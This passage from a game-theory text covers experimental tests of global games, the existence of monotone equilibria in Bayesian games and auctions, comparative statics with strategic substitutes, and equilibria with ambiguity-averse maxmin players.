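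When everybody sees $Y$, there are two equilibria over a wide range of states. With $T=20$ and $Z=60$, for example, everybody choosing B and nobody choosing B are both equilibria whenever $Y$ lies between 20 and 76. When signals are private, the theory predicts a single threshold. The table compares the predicted thresholds with the average state above which B succeeded, for participants new to the experiment.

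| Sure payment $T$ | Hurdle parameter $Z$ | Public: payoff-dominant threshold | Public: global-game limit | Public: observed | Private: unique equilibrium | Private: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 60 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 54.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 52.8 |

Participants earn the most at the payoff-dominant threshold, because they choose B whenever B would pay more than A if it succeeded. The rows with $Z=100$ use data from only two sessions for each kind of information, and those with $Z=60$ use data from nine or ten.

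In 92% of cases, a first-time participant's ten choices in a round were consistent with a threshold and included no dominated action. The theory predicts this only when signals are private, because with public information there are also equilibria in which people choose B in some states and A in higher ones. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that a threshold is the best reply to almost any uncertainty about what others will do.

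The thresholds also moved in the predicted directions, rising with a higher sure payment and with a higher hurdle for success (a lower $Z$). But the sizes of the shifts often differed from the predictions. With private information and $Z=60$, raising $T$ from 20 to 50 raised the threshold by about 11 points instead of the predicted 24. At $T=50$, participants chose B much more readily than the theory predicts.

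The order of treatments also affected behavior, which a unique equilibrium does not allow for. With private information, $T=20$ and $Z=60$, the average threshold was 45.9 in sessions that began with $T=20$ and 42.4 in sessions that began with $T=50$. Many participants reported that they chose B whenever the number they saw exceeded $T$ by some margin, which they adjusted with experience. With $T=50$ a small margin is enough, because fewer people have to choose B at such high states. Participants who began with $T=50$ may have carried that small margin over to $T=20$.

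Allowing for other factors, thresholds were only about 2.5 points lower with public than with private information, which made a successful attack 3 percentage points more likely. Play was also orderly despite the multiple equilibria under public information. In the nine newcomer sessions with public information, $T=20$ and $Z=60$, the thresholds all lay between 33 and 48, although the theory allows anything from 20 to 76. States where attacks succeeded were cleanly separated from states where they failed in 24 of 26 cases with public information, but in only 9 of 24 with private signals. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), concludes that the global-game solution predicts how behaviour responds to payoffs, but that public information moves thresholds away from it towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

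An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Nagel and Roc Armenter found that play converged to the private-information equilibrium under both conditions. But in their game that equilibrium was also the safest choice, so caution would explain the result equally well.

People may also behave roughly as the theory predicts without reasoning as it assumes. In symmetric games with two actions, the global-game solution equals the best reply to Laplacian beliefs, under which every share of players choosing an action is equally likely. A participant could reach it in one step, without iterated elimination. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, separated the two explanations by using asymmetric players, for whom the predictions differ. The best reply to Laplacian beliefs predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution.

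## Monotone equilibria without strategic complementarity

In the results so far, strategies rise with a player's own type and best replies rise with the rivals' actions. A game can have either kind of monotonicity without the other. For example, in one earlier game with falling beliefs, actions were complementary, but in the only equilibrium one firm adopted the technology only when its type was low.

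The opposite case arises in the earlier game, where a rival's adoption hurts an adopter, if the types are instead independent and equally likely. A firm still gains $v_i-2a_j+0.7$ by adopting. If it expects its rival to adopt with probability $q$, it gains $0.7-2q$ as L and $1.3-2q$ as H. Type H gains more at every $q$, so best replies rise with type, but they fall as $q$ rises. The game has three pure-strategy equilibria. In one, both firms adopt only as H. In the other two, one firm always adopts and the other never does. All these strategies are monotone, but no equilibrium lies above another.

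### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays their own bid. Reny (2011) notes in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* that such auctions lack strategic complementarity. For example, suppose bids are whole numbers, a coin toss settles ties, and a bidder values the object at 10. The rival bids 2 when their value is low and more when it is high, with even odds. If the rival's high bid is 4, the bidder's best bid is 5, which always wins. If the rival's high bid rises to 8, the bidder's best bid falls to 3, which wins only when the rival's value is low. Under strategic complementarity, a higher rival bid would not lower the bidder's best bid.

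| Rival's bid when their value is high | Bidder's best bid | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 |

The bidder responds to a small increase by bidding more. After a large increase, the bidder gives up on beating the high-value rival and bids just enough to beat the low-value one.

Bids still rise with value. If values are independent and a bid of $b$ wins with probability $P(b)$, a bidder with value $v$ expects $(v-b)P(b)$. Raising the bid from $b$ to $b'$ changes this by

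$$v\,[P(b')-P(b)]-[b'P(b')-bP(b)],$$

which rises with $v$ because a higher bid wins at least as often. This holds whatever strategies the rivals use.

When values are affiliated, the chance of winning $P(b\mid v)$ also depends on the bidder's own value, because a bidder with a high value expects rivals to have high values too. The logarithm of the expected payoff is $\log(v-b)+\log P(b\mid v)$. The first term has the positive cross-derivative $1/(v-b)^2$. The second has increasing differences if the rivals' bids rise with their values, because raising the bid then increases the chance of winning by a larger proportion when the bidder expects rivals with higher values. So higher values again lead to higher bids, as long as the rivals' strategies are monotone.

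### From strategies to cut-offs

Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proved that a monotone equilibrium exists under her single-crossing condition, which requires each player's expected payoff to have the single-crossing property defined earlier whenever all the rivals use monotone strategies. The condition does not restrict how best replies respond to changes in the rivals' strategies.

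Athey assumes that each player's type is a number and that types have a joint density, so that no single type has positive probability. With finitely many actions $A_0<A_1<\dots<A_M$, a monotone strategy is a step function. If types lie between 0 and 1, one can describe it by a list of cut-offs

$$0\le x_1\le x_2\le\dots\le x_M\le 1,$$

where $x_m$ is the type at which the player moves up to $A_m$ or beyond. The action exactly at a cut-off does not affect anyone else's expected payoff.

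These lists form a closed, bounded and convex set, so we can use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. By the theorem, if a rule assigns to each point of such a set a nonempty convex subset of it, and the graph of the rule is closed, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here the rule assigns to the players' cut-offs all the lists that are best replies to them, so a fixed point is an equilibrium. Single crossing ensures that each player has at least one such list. The graph is closed because expected payoffs vary continuously with the rivals' cut-offs when types have a density.

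The remaining requirement is that an average of two best-reply lists is also a best reply. Suppose a player has a low, a middle and a high action, and the lists $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ are both best replies. Their average, $(0.4,0.6)$, assigns the middle action to type 0.5, while the first list assigns it the high action and the second assigns it the low action. The middle action is still optimal for type 0.5. It is optimal for type 0.7 under the second list, and by single crossing, type 0.7's optimal actions are above type 0.5's in the strong set order. The smaller of type 0.5's high action and type 0.7's middle action, which is the middle action, must therefore be optimal for type 0.5.

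For example, suppose two bidders have independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and bids must be multiples of 0.2. In one equilibrium, each bidder bids 0 if their value is below 0.286, 0.2 if it is between 0.286 and 0.667, and 0.4 if it is higher. A bidder with value 0.667 is indifferent between bidding 0.2, which wins with probability 0.476, and bidding 0.4, which wins with probability 0.833, because both give an expected payoff of 0.222.

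If both bidders start by always bidding 0 and repeatedly best-respond, the lower cut-off falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.28 and 0.265, then rises towards 0.286. The process converges here, but the cut-off changes direction, which it would not do if actions were complementary. In Athey's numerical trials, simple iteration did not appear to converge. She computed equilibria by averaging each new list of cut-offs with the old one, or by using variants of Newton's method.

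### From finite to continuous actions

When actions vary continuously, Athey takes monotone equilibria for finer and finer grids of actions. The strategies are increasing functions with common bounds, so by Helly's selection theorem a subsequence converges to increasing strategies. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium of the game with continuous actions. In the auction with continuous bids, the well-known equilibrium is to bid half one's value. Equilibrium bids are within 0.15 of this when bids vary in steps of 0.2, and within 0.05 when the steps are 0.05.

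Auctions need an extra argument because a bidder's payoff jumps when a losing bid becomes a winning one. The limit could fail to be an equilibrium if two bidders made the same bid $b$ with positive probability. On a fine enough grid, almost all the types that bid $b$ in the limit would bid very close to $b$. One of the bidders could bid slightly more and beat nearly all of the other's types at almost no extra cost, so the strategies on that grid could not have been an equilibrium. This requires that the bidder wants to win at $b$, which Athey establishes separately.

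Her results cover first-price auctions in which bidders differ in their value distributions, attitudes to risk and reserve prices. Private values may be affiliated, provided bidders are not too fond of risk. When a bidder's value may also depend in a general way on the others' affiliated information, she verifies the condition only for two bidders.

The results also cover price competition with log-supermodular profits and affiliated costs. Such profits caused difficulties earlier because a firm could respond to a rival's higher price by lowering its own. A monotone equilibrium, in which firms with higher costs charge more, can still exist.

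### Why types must be spread out

In matching pennies with only one type per player, every strategy is trivially monotone and the single-crossing condition holds, but there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If each player instead has a type drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 that doesn't affect payoffs, it is an equilibrium for both to choose heads when their type is below 0.5 and tails when it is above. The types act as private coin tosses, which is why the theorem requires a type distribution without atoms, meaning that no single type has positive probability.

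Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal found a version of matching pennies that has no pure-strategy equilibrium even though types have a density. The pair of types is uniformly distributed on the triangle $0\le t_1\le t_2\le1$, so each player's type is informative about the other's. The player who wants to match has a monotone best reply to a monotone strategy, but the other player's best reply falls with type, which violates single crossing.

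### Several dimensions

David McAdams extended Athey's theorem in 2003 to actions and types that are vectors. This covers multi-unit auctions in which bidders submit a bid for each unit. Besides single crossing, he requires expected payoffs to be quasi-supermodular in the player's own action, meaning that if $x$ is at least as good as $x\wedge y$, then $x\vee y$ is at least as good as $y$, and the same holds with "strictly better" in place of "at least as good". Like Athey, he shows that the set of monotone best replies is convex in a suitable sense, and applies a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem.

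Reny found that convexity is unnecessary. His proof uses a theorem of Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery from 1946, for which it is enough that each set of best replies is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving the set. Let types lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar s$ be a player's greatest monotone best reply. For any other monotone best reply $s$ and any $\tau$ from 0 to 1, define

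$$h_\tau(t)=\begin{cases}s(t)&\text{if } t\le 1-\tau \text{ and } \tau<1,\\ \bar s(t)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As $\tau$ increases, more of the high types switch from $s$ to $\bar s$. At every $\tau$, almost every type plays a best reply, so $h_\tau$ is a best reply. It is monotone because the types that have switched are the highest ones and $\bar s$ is at least as high as $s$. It changes continuously with $\tau$ because a small interval of types has a small probability.

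The set of monotone strategies may not be convex even when the action set is simple. Suppose a player can choose $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$. No two of the first three actions are comparable, so a monotone strategy uses at most one of them, for types up to some cut-off, and $(1,1)$ above it. Varying the cut-off gives a line segment of strategies for each of the three actions, and the segments meet at the strategy that always plays $(1,1)$. Together they form a Y, which is contractible but not convex.

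Reny's theorem also lets the analyst choose the order on types to suit the game. Consider an auction of two units at a uniform price, in which a bidder values the units at $t_1$ and $t_2$, both between 0 and 1. If the bidder is risk averse, a more valuable first unit makes winning a second one add less utility. The bidder may then lower the second bid to keep the price down. McAdams found an auction of this kind without a monotone equilibrium in undominated bids under the componentwise order. Reny instead ranks $t'$ above $t$ only if $t_1'\ge t_1$ and

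$$t_2'-t_2\;\ge\;\alpha\,(t_1'-t_1),\qquad \alpha=\frac{u'(-2)}{u'(2)}-1,$$

where $u$ is the bidder's utility for money. If $u'(x)=e^{-0.1x}$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.49, so the value of the second unit must rise by at least about half as much as that of the first. A higher type then gets more utility from each additional unit, and a monotone equilibrium exists in which bidders avoid trivially excessive bids. With risk neutrality $\alpha$ is 0, which gives back the componentwise order.

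### Assumptions and conclusions compared

| | Athey | McAdams | Reny | Van Zandt and Vives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary actions between players | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Condition on replies to monotone strategies | Single crossing | Single crossing and quasi-supermodularity | Monotone best replies exist, and the join of any two is a best reply | Follows from the three conditions on payoffs and beliefs |
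| Order on types | Numbers | Vectors, componentwise | Partial order | Partial order |
| Atomless types | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of beliefs | Common prior | Common prior | Common prior | Any interim beliefs that rise with type |
| Payoffs continuous in actions | Yes, with a separate argument for auctions | Yes | Yes, with limits of finite grids for auctions | Yes |
| Who plays a best reply | Almost every type | Almost every type | Almost every type | Every type |
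| Result | A monotone equilibrium | A monotone equilibrium | A monotone equilibrium | Greatest and least equilibria, both monotone, with an iteration that finds them and comparative statics |

With finitely many actions, continuity in actions holds automatically. Reny regards the existence result of Van Zandt and Vives as perhaps the strongest possible for games with strategic complementarities, and the two approaches as complementary. The fixed-point theorems behind the single-crossing results do not determine which equilibrium is found, or which way it moves when the game changes.

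### When actions are substitutes

If best replies fall as rivals' actions rise, the actions are strategic substitutes. In Roy and Sabarwal, in *On the (non-)lattice structure of the equilibrium set in games*, the main result is that no two distinct equilibria of such a game can be ranked. The reason is simple when best replies are unique. Let $g$ be the joint best-reply function, and suppose $x$ and $y$ are equilibria with $x\ge y$. Then

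$$x=g(x)\le g(y)=y,$$

so $x=y$. A game with several equilibria therefore has no greatest or least one.

A change that encourages every player to do more now has two opposing effects. Each player wants to do more if the others' actions stay fixed, but wants to do less because the others do more. In the opening example, a subsidy of 0.4 to adopters removes the equilibrium in which both firms adopt only when their type is H. If one firm kept doing this, the other would adopt whatever its type. In each of the two remaining pure-strategy equilibria, one firm always adopts and the other never does. The subsidy can therefore cause a firm that used to adopt half the time to stop adopting altogether.

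Reversing the order of one firm's actions restores complementarity, as in the earlier quantity duopoly, but in the new order the subsidy raises one firm's best reply and lowers the other's, so the theorem on changes in payoffs does not apply.

*Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) gives a condition under which all actions nevertheless rise. Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium before the parameter rises, let $g$ be the joint best-reply function afterwards, and let $y=g(x^*)$. If $g(y)\ge x^*$, the new game has an equilibrium at or above $x^*$. The proof uses the fact that $g$ is decreasing, so for any $x$ between $x^*$ and $y$, $g(x)$ lies between $g(y)$ and $g(x^*)=y$, and hence between $x^*$ and $y$. If $g$ is continuous and the actions between $x^*$ and $y$ form a compact convex set, $g$ has a fixed point there.

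Their main example is a duopoly in which firms choose quantities and share a subsidy unequally. The price is $12-x_1-x_2$ and each firm's unit cost is 3, so without a subsidy each firm produces 3. Now suppose the government pays firm 1 a subsidy of $3\xi$ per unit and firm 2 a subsidy of $3(1-\xi)$ per unit, so that the two rates always sum to 3.

| Firm 1's share $\xi$ | $g(y)$ for firms 1 and 2 | New equilibrium outputs |
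|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.38, 3.38 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.60, 3.15 | 3.8, 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.28, 2.48 | 4.7, 2.3 |

At a share of 0.9, firm 2 still receives a subsidy of 0.3 per unit, but its rival's expansion more than offsets the subsidy. Both outputs rise if $\xi$ is strictly between one third and two thirds.

Monaco and Sabarwal (2012), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, reach a weaker conclusion that holds more widely, including in games such as crime and policing, where more crime leads to more enforcement but more enforcement leads to less crime. Suppose an increase in a parameter encourages every player to act higher. If at least one player has a unique best reply that strictly falls as the others' actions rise, no equilibrium after the increase lies below one from before it. Some players' actions can still fall. In one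 of their duopolies, an increase in demand moves the three equilibria from $(2,4)$, $(0.5,7)$ and $(4,0)$ to about $(1.69,8.63)$, $(1,10)$ and $(6,0)$. In the first, firm 1's output falls from 2 to 1.69 while firm 2's more than doubles.

### Comparative statics without lattices

Another way to extend the theory keeps complementarity but relaxes the requirement that actions form a lattice. Che, Kim and Kojima (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, replace the least upper bound of two elements with the set of their minimal upper bounds, those with no other upper bound below them. In the set

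$$\{(0,0),(1,0),(0,1),(2,1),(1,2),(3,3)\},$$

the elements $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have two minimal upper bounds, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so the set is not a lattice. It is what they call a complete pseudo lattice, as is every compact set that has a greatest and a least element and a suitably closed order.

The comparison of equilibrium sets uses the weak set order. Set $A$ is above set $B$ in this order if every member of $B$ has a member of $A$ at or above it, and every member of $A$ has a member of $B$ at or below it. The weak set order places $\{1,2,3,4\}$ above $\{-0.5,0.5,1.5,2.5\}$, though the strong set order does not rank them. If both sets have greatest and least members, $A$ is above $B$ exactly when the greatest member of $A$ is at or above that of $B$ and the same is true of their least members.

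Che and colleagues generalise Tarski's theorem to rules that assign a set of points to each point of a complete pseudo lattice. If such a rule is suitably monotone, it has a greatest and a least fixed point, and when the rule shifts up, so does the set of fixed points. The theorem can therefore be applied when players choose mixed strategies, even though probability distributions over multidimensional actions do not form a lattice. In games with complementarities, including some with discontinuous payoffs, the greatest and least pure-strategy equilibria also bound the mixed-strategy equilibria, and these bounds rise with the parameter.

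The method also applies to perfect equilibria, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975 to rule out behaviour that is optimal only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Che and colleagues study games in which players must choose every open set of actions with at least some small probability. Each game has extremal equilibria that rise with the parameter, and this order still holds in the limit as the required probabilities go to zero.

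### Monotone equilibria in dominated actions

Mistakes matter because a monotone equilibrium can involve implausible behaviour. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, give the example of a first-price auction with whole-number bids from 0 to 8, in which bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 5 and bidder 2's between 7 and 8. In one monotone equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 loses and so pays nothing, but bidding 5 is weakly dominated by bidding 0, because it never does better and does worse if bidder 2 bids low.

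Even in a game with strategic complementarities, the greatest equilibrium can use weakly dominated strategies. Suppose each of two firms decides whether to adopt a technology. Adopting yields 0 if the rival also adopts and $-1$ if it does not, while staying out always yields 0. In the greatest equilibrium both firms adopt, although adopting is weakly dominated by staying out.

One might hope that every game covered by Athey, McAdams and Reny has some monotone equilibrium without dominated actions. He and colleagues found a counterexample. Player 1 chooses from $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and an even mixture of the two middle actions weakly dominates both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Since the middle actions are not comparable, a monotone strategy that avoids dominated actions must use the same middle action for every type. Player 2 has two undominated actions, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The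 best replies then go round in a circle:

- if player 1 chooses $(0,1)$, player 2 prefers $(0,1)$;
- if player 2 chooses $(0,1)$, player 1 prefers $(1,0)$;
- if player 1 chooses $(1,0)$, player 2 prefers $(0,0)$;
- if player 2 chooses $(0,0)$, player 1 prefers $(0,1)$.

The game does have a monotone equilibrium, but player 1 uses only the dominated actions $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in it.

He and colleagues solve this problem with stronger conditions. Suppose that, whenever rivals use monotone strategies, each player's expected payoff is supermodular in their own action and has increasing differences in their own action and type. Then a perfect monotone equilibrium exists. In such an equilibrium, almost every type's action remains optimal along some sequence of rivals' strategies that give every action positive probability, with the probability of deviating from equilibrium shrinking to zero. With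 finitely many actions, this rules out weakly dominated ones. The theorem doesn't require players' actions to be complements.

The counterexample satisfies increasing differences, since payoffs do not depend on types, but player 1's payoff is only quasi-supermodular. A second example, with two actions per player, shows that single crossing cannot replace increasing differences. If player 2 switches from the low action to the high one at type $x_2$, player 1's gain from the high action is

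$$\left(\tfrac74-2x_2\right)\left(1+\tfrac{x_2}{6}-\tfrac23t_1\right).$$

The second factor is always positive, so all of player 1's types rank the actions the same way, and single crossing holds. The only monotone equilibrium has $x_2=\tfrac78$, which makes every type of player 1 indifferent, and player 1 switches to the high action at type $\tfrac45$. If player 2 makes occasional mistakes, player 1's low types strictly prefer the high action and the high types strictly prefer the low one, so the monotone equilibrium no longer exists.

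In the first-price auction with independent private values and risk-neutral bidders, the expected payoff has increasing differences, by the earlier formula for the gain from a higher bid. A perfect monotone equilibrium therefore exists when bids come from a finite grid. He and colleagues extend the result to the uniform-price auction with risk-averse bidders, using Reny's order on types. They also extend it to first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition with affiliated types and continuous actions.

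## Cautious players with several priors

In every game so far, each type has had a single interim belief, but a player may know too little to settle on one. A type H firm in the adoption game might think that the probability of a high rival lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and have no reason to favour any number in that range. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a player does not describe by a single probability distribution. If players facing ambiguity judge each action by its worst case, their actions may stop being complements, even if they are complements in every state of the world.

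### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin rule

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people make choices that no probabilities can explain. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the colour, or one of the colours, bet on. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that they thought red more likely than black, and the second, since both bets include yellow, would mean that they thought black more likely than red.

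Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed in 1989 that such a person has a closed and convex set $C$ of priors, and values an option $f$ at its lowest expected utility over that set:

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP.$$

Suppose $C$ contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. A bet on red then wins with probability 1/3 under every distribution in $C$, while a bet on black may win with probability 0. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 under every distribution, while a bet on "red or yellow" may win with probability only 1/3. A player who follows the maxmin rule therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as Ellsberg described.

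Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two options never dislikes a mixture of them. In the urn, neither a bet on black nor a bet on yellow guarantees any chance of winning, but a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Another assumption weakens the independence axiom of expected utility. Mixing two options with the same third option has to preserve their ranking only if the third has a constant payoff, which cannot hedge against anything. Together with standard assumptions, these determine the set of priors uniquely.

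### Games with sets of priors

Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, applied the maxmin rule to Bayesian games with finitely many actions and states. Each player has a set of priors, updates it after receiving a private signal, and judges every action by its lowest expected payoff over the updated set. There are several sensible ways to update. Under full Bayesian updating, the player applies Bayes' rule to every prior. Under maximum likelihood updating, the player applies it only to the priors that gave the observed signal the highest probability.

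The choice of rule can decide whether an equilibrium exists. In one of Kajii and Ui's examples, which we can read as a joint investment, the state is 1, 2a, 2b or 3. States 1 and 3 have probability 0.25 each, and states 2a and 2b share the remaining 0.5 in an unknown proportion. Player 1 knows the state. In states 2a and 2b, player 1 always gains by investing, and in states 1 and 3, player 1 wants to make the same choice as player 2. Player 2 learns only whether the state is in {1, 2a} or in {2b, 3}. Player 2 gets 1 from staying out, 3 from investing if player 1 also invests, and 0 from investing alone.

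With full Bayesian updating, it is an equilibrium for player 2 never to invest and for player 1 to invest only in 2a and 2b. After learning {1, 2a}, player 2 fears that 2a had zero prior probability, in which case the state is 1 and player 1 stays out. After {2b, 3}, player 2 fears for the same reason that the state is 3. No single prior in the set supports this behaviour, because each one gives 2a or 2b a probability of at least 0.25. After one of the two signals, player 1 therefore invests with probability at least one half, and player 2 expects at least 1.5 from investing. The equilibrium also fails under maximum likelihood updating. The prior that makes {1, 2a} most likely gives 2a all of the 0.5 probability that 2a and 2b share, so after that signal player 1 invests with probability 2/3 and player 2 expects 2 from investing.

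Full Bayesian updating can also make players regret having received information, because with several priors a plan that is best before a signal may no longer be best after it. In another of Kajii and Ui's examples, a safe action pays 0, and a risky action pays 1 unless a rare event occurs, when it pays $-2$. If the event has a known probability below 1/3, a player without further information takes the risk. Kajii and Ui then give the player a signal with two possible values, and choose the priors so that, after either value, at least one prior makes the event certain. The player now plays safe after both values, although committing in advance to the risky action would have been better. A second player who wants to match this one must also play safe, even with no doubt about the event's probability.

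Kajii and Ui prove that two kinds of equilibrium exist. The two differ because a cautious player may strictly prefer to randomise, as with the coin toss in Ellsberg's urn. In a mixed equilibrium, each type chooses its best lottery over actions. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each type takes a single action that is at least as good as any other single action, and the probabilities describe only what the other players expect. Both proofs use Kakutani's theorem, which requires convex sets. The best lotteries form a convex set because a minimum of linear functions is concave, and the set of all lotteries over a type's best single actions is always convex. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Players' Ambiguities on External Factors* (Yang, 2017) extends both results beyond finite games.

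Azrieli and Teper (2009), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, show that an equilibrium exists in every game if and only if the players are averse to uncertainty. They allow any continuous preferences over lists of expected payoffs, one for each state, under which higher payoffs are better. Players are averse to uncertainty if they never consider a mixture of two such lists worse than both. Optimists who judge actions by their best case violate this condition. For any player who violates it, they construct a game against one opponent that has no equilibrium, because the player always prefers some single action to a half-and-half lottery and the best replies in single actions form a cycle. If preferences must also stay the same when a constant is added to every payoff or all payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, only maxmin players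 are sure to have an equilibrium in every game.

These theorems guarantee that an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies. They do not show that there is a greatest or least equilibrium, or that higher types take higher actions.

### Where the monotonicity proof breaks

The proof that best replies rise relies on the linearity of expectation, which lets a player average the gain from a higher action. A cautious player with a set $C$ of priors instead compares two minima,

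$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(a')]-\min_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(a)],$$

and different priors may attain them. In the following game there are two states, and the player considers every prior over them possible.

| Rival's action | Player's action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | High | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 | 0 |
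| High | High | −4 | 9 | −4 |

Switching from the low to the high action lowers the player's payoff by 4 in state 1 and raises it by 4 in state 2, whatever the rival does. An expected-utility player would therefore make the same choice whether the rival plays low or high. The cautious player chooses the high action when the rival plays low and the low action when the rival plays high.

The high action in effect shifts 4 units of payoff from state 1 to state 2. This shift works as insurance against a low rival, where state 2 is the bad state, but against a high rival state 1 is the bad state and the shift makes it worse. The problem remains when lotteries are allowed, because the cautious player's best lottery plays the high action with probability 5/8 against a low rival, which secures 2.5 in both states, but with probability zero against a high one.

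As a result, a game can have complementary actions in every state and still have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose the rival gains 0.5 from the high action if the cautious player also chooses it, and loses 0.5 otherwise. The rival then wants to match the cautious player, who wants to do the opposite of the rival. The only equilibrium is mixed, with the cautious player choosing the high action with probability 0.5 and the rival choosing it with probability 0.1. Tarski's theorem does not apply, and the iterations from the highest and lowest strategies have no pure-strategy equilibrium to converge to.

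The same problem arises with the condition of complementary types. If we read the rival's two actions in the table as the player's own two types, the gain from the high action is the same for both types in each state, but the higher type takes the lower action.

### When one prior is always the worst

The proof still works if each type's set of beliefs contains one that gives the lowest expected payoff whatever action the type takes and whatever strategies its rivals use. The cautious player then behaves exactly like an expected-utility player with that belief, so the game is an ordinary Bayesian game. If it is also a monotone supermodular game, all the earlier results apply.

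This happens most naturally when players benefit from one another's higher actions. Suppose a player's payoff never falls when rivals take higher actions or have higher types, and the set of beliefs contains one that all the others dominate. That lowest belief is the worst for every action when rivals use monotone strategies, but it may not be when their strategies fall with type. The iterations from the highest and lowest strategies use only monotone strategies, so they still find the greatest and least monotone equilibria, but a further argument is needed to show that every other equilibrium lies between them.

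In the adoption game with $k=0$, the greatest equilibrium was "only H adopts". Now suppose type H believes the probability that its rival is H lies between 0.5 and 0.7, while type L still puts it at 0.3. These beliefs arise if the firms consider every mixture of the original prior and the earlier alternative, in which type H's probability was 0.5, and use full Bayesian updating. If the rival adopts only as H, the worst belief for an adopter of type H is 0.5. Type H would then lose 0.1 by adopting, as it did when it was certain the probability was 0.5, so the equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, nobody adopts. Raising the upper end of the range from 0.7 to 0.9 would not change this result.

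Against a rival who adopts only when its type is L, type H's worst belief is 0.7 instead. This creates no further equilibria, because the payoff from staying out is always 0 and the worst-case payoff from adopting never falls when more of the rival's types adopt. The bounds therefore also cover non-monotone strategies here.

With maximum likelihood updating, "only H adopts" would still be an equilibrium. The original prior gives type H a probability of 0.5, while the other prior gives it only 0.375, so a firm that learns it is type H keeps only the original prior and assigns probability 0.7 to its rival also being type H.

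The effect of caution also depends on which action is risky. Suppose an adopter gets $v_i-1.2+k$ whatever the rival does, while a firm that stays out loses 1 if its rival adopts, perhaps because customers move to the new standard. The gain from adopting is still $v_i+a_j-1.2+k$, so expected-utility players have the same equilibria as in the original game. But for a cautious firm that stays out, the worst belief is now 0.7. At $k=0$, if the rival adopts only when it is type H, type H gets $-0.6$ by adopting and at worst $-0.7$ by staying out, so it adopts. "Only H adopts" is again an equilibrium, although it would not be if type H were sure that the probability was 0.5.

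### How to rank sets of beliefs

In general, the worst belief may differ across actions, so one needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is higher than another. Dziewulski and Quah (2024), in *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, extend first-order stochastic dominance to sets of priors for this purpose.

They consider a single decision-maker who chooses a number $x$ and gets $g(x,s)$ in state $s$, also a number. For each value of a parameter $t$, there is a compact and convex set $\Lambda(t)$ of distributions over states, and the decision-maker values $x$ at

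$$f(x,t)=\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda(t)}\int g(x,s)\,d\lambda(s).$$

In the 2021 working paper of the same title, Dziewulski and Quah distinguish two conditions. Write $\lambda'\succeq\lambda$ if $\lambda'$ first-order stochastically dominates $\lambda$. For every $t'\ge t$,

- **F1:** for every $\lambda'\in\Lambda(t')$ there is a $\lambda\in\Lambda(t)$ with $\lambda'\succeq\lambda$;
- **F2:** for every $\lambda\in\Lambda(t)$ and $\lambda'\in\Lambda(t')$ there are $\mu\in\Lambda(t)$ and $\mu'\in\Lambda(t')$ with
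$$\lambda'\succeq\mu,\qquad \mu'\succeq\lambda,\qquad \tfrac12\lambda+\tfrac12\lambda'=\tfrac12\mu+\tfrac12\mu'.$$

F1 holds exactly when the worst-case expected value of every increasing function rises with $t$. F2 is stronger, and holds exactly when every $g$ with increasing differences gives an $f$ with increasing differences. The four distributions in F2 form a parallelogram.

With two states, each set is an interval of probabilities for the higher state. F1 then requires the lower end of the interval to rise with $t$, and F2 requires both ends to rise. The upper end matters because some actions may do badly in the higher state, as staying out does in the last version of the adoption game.

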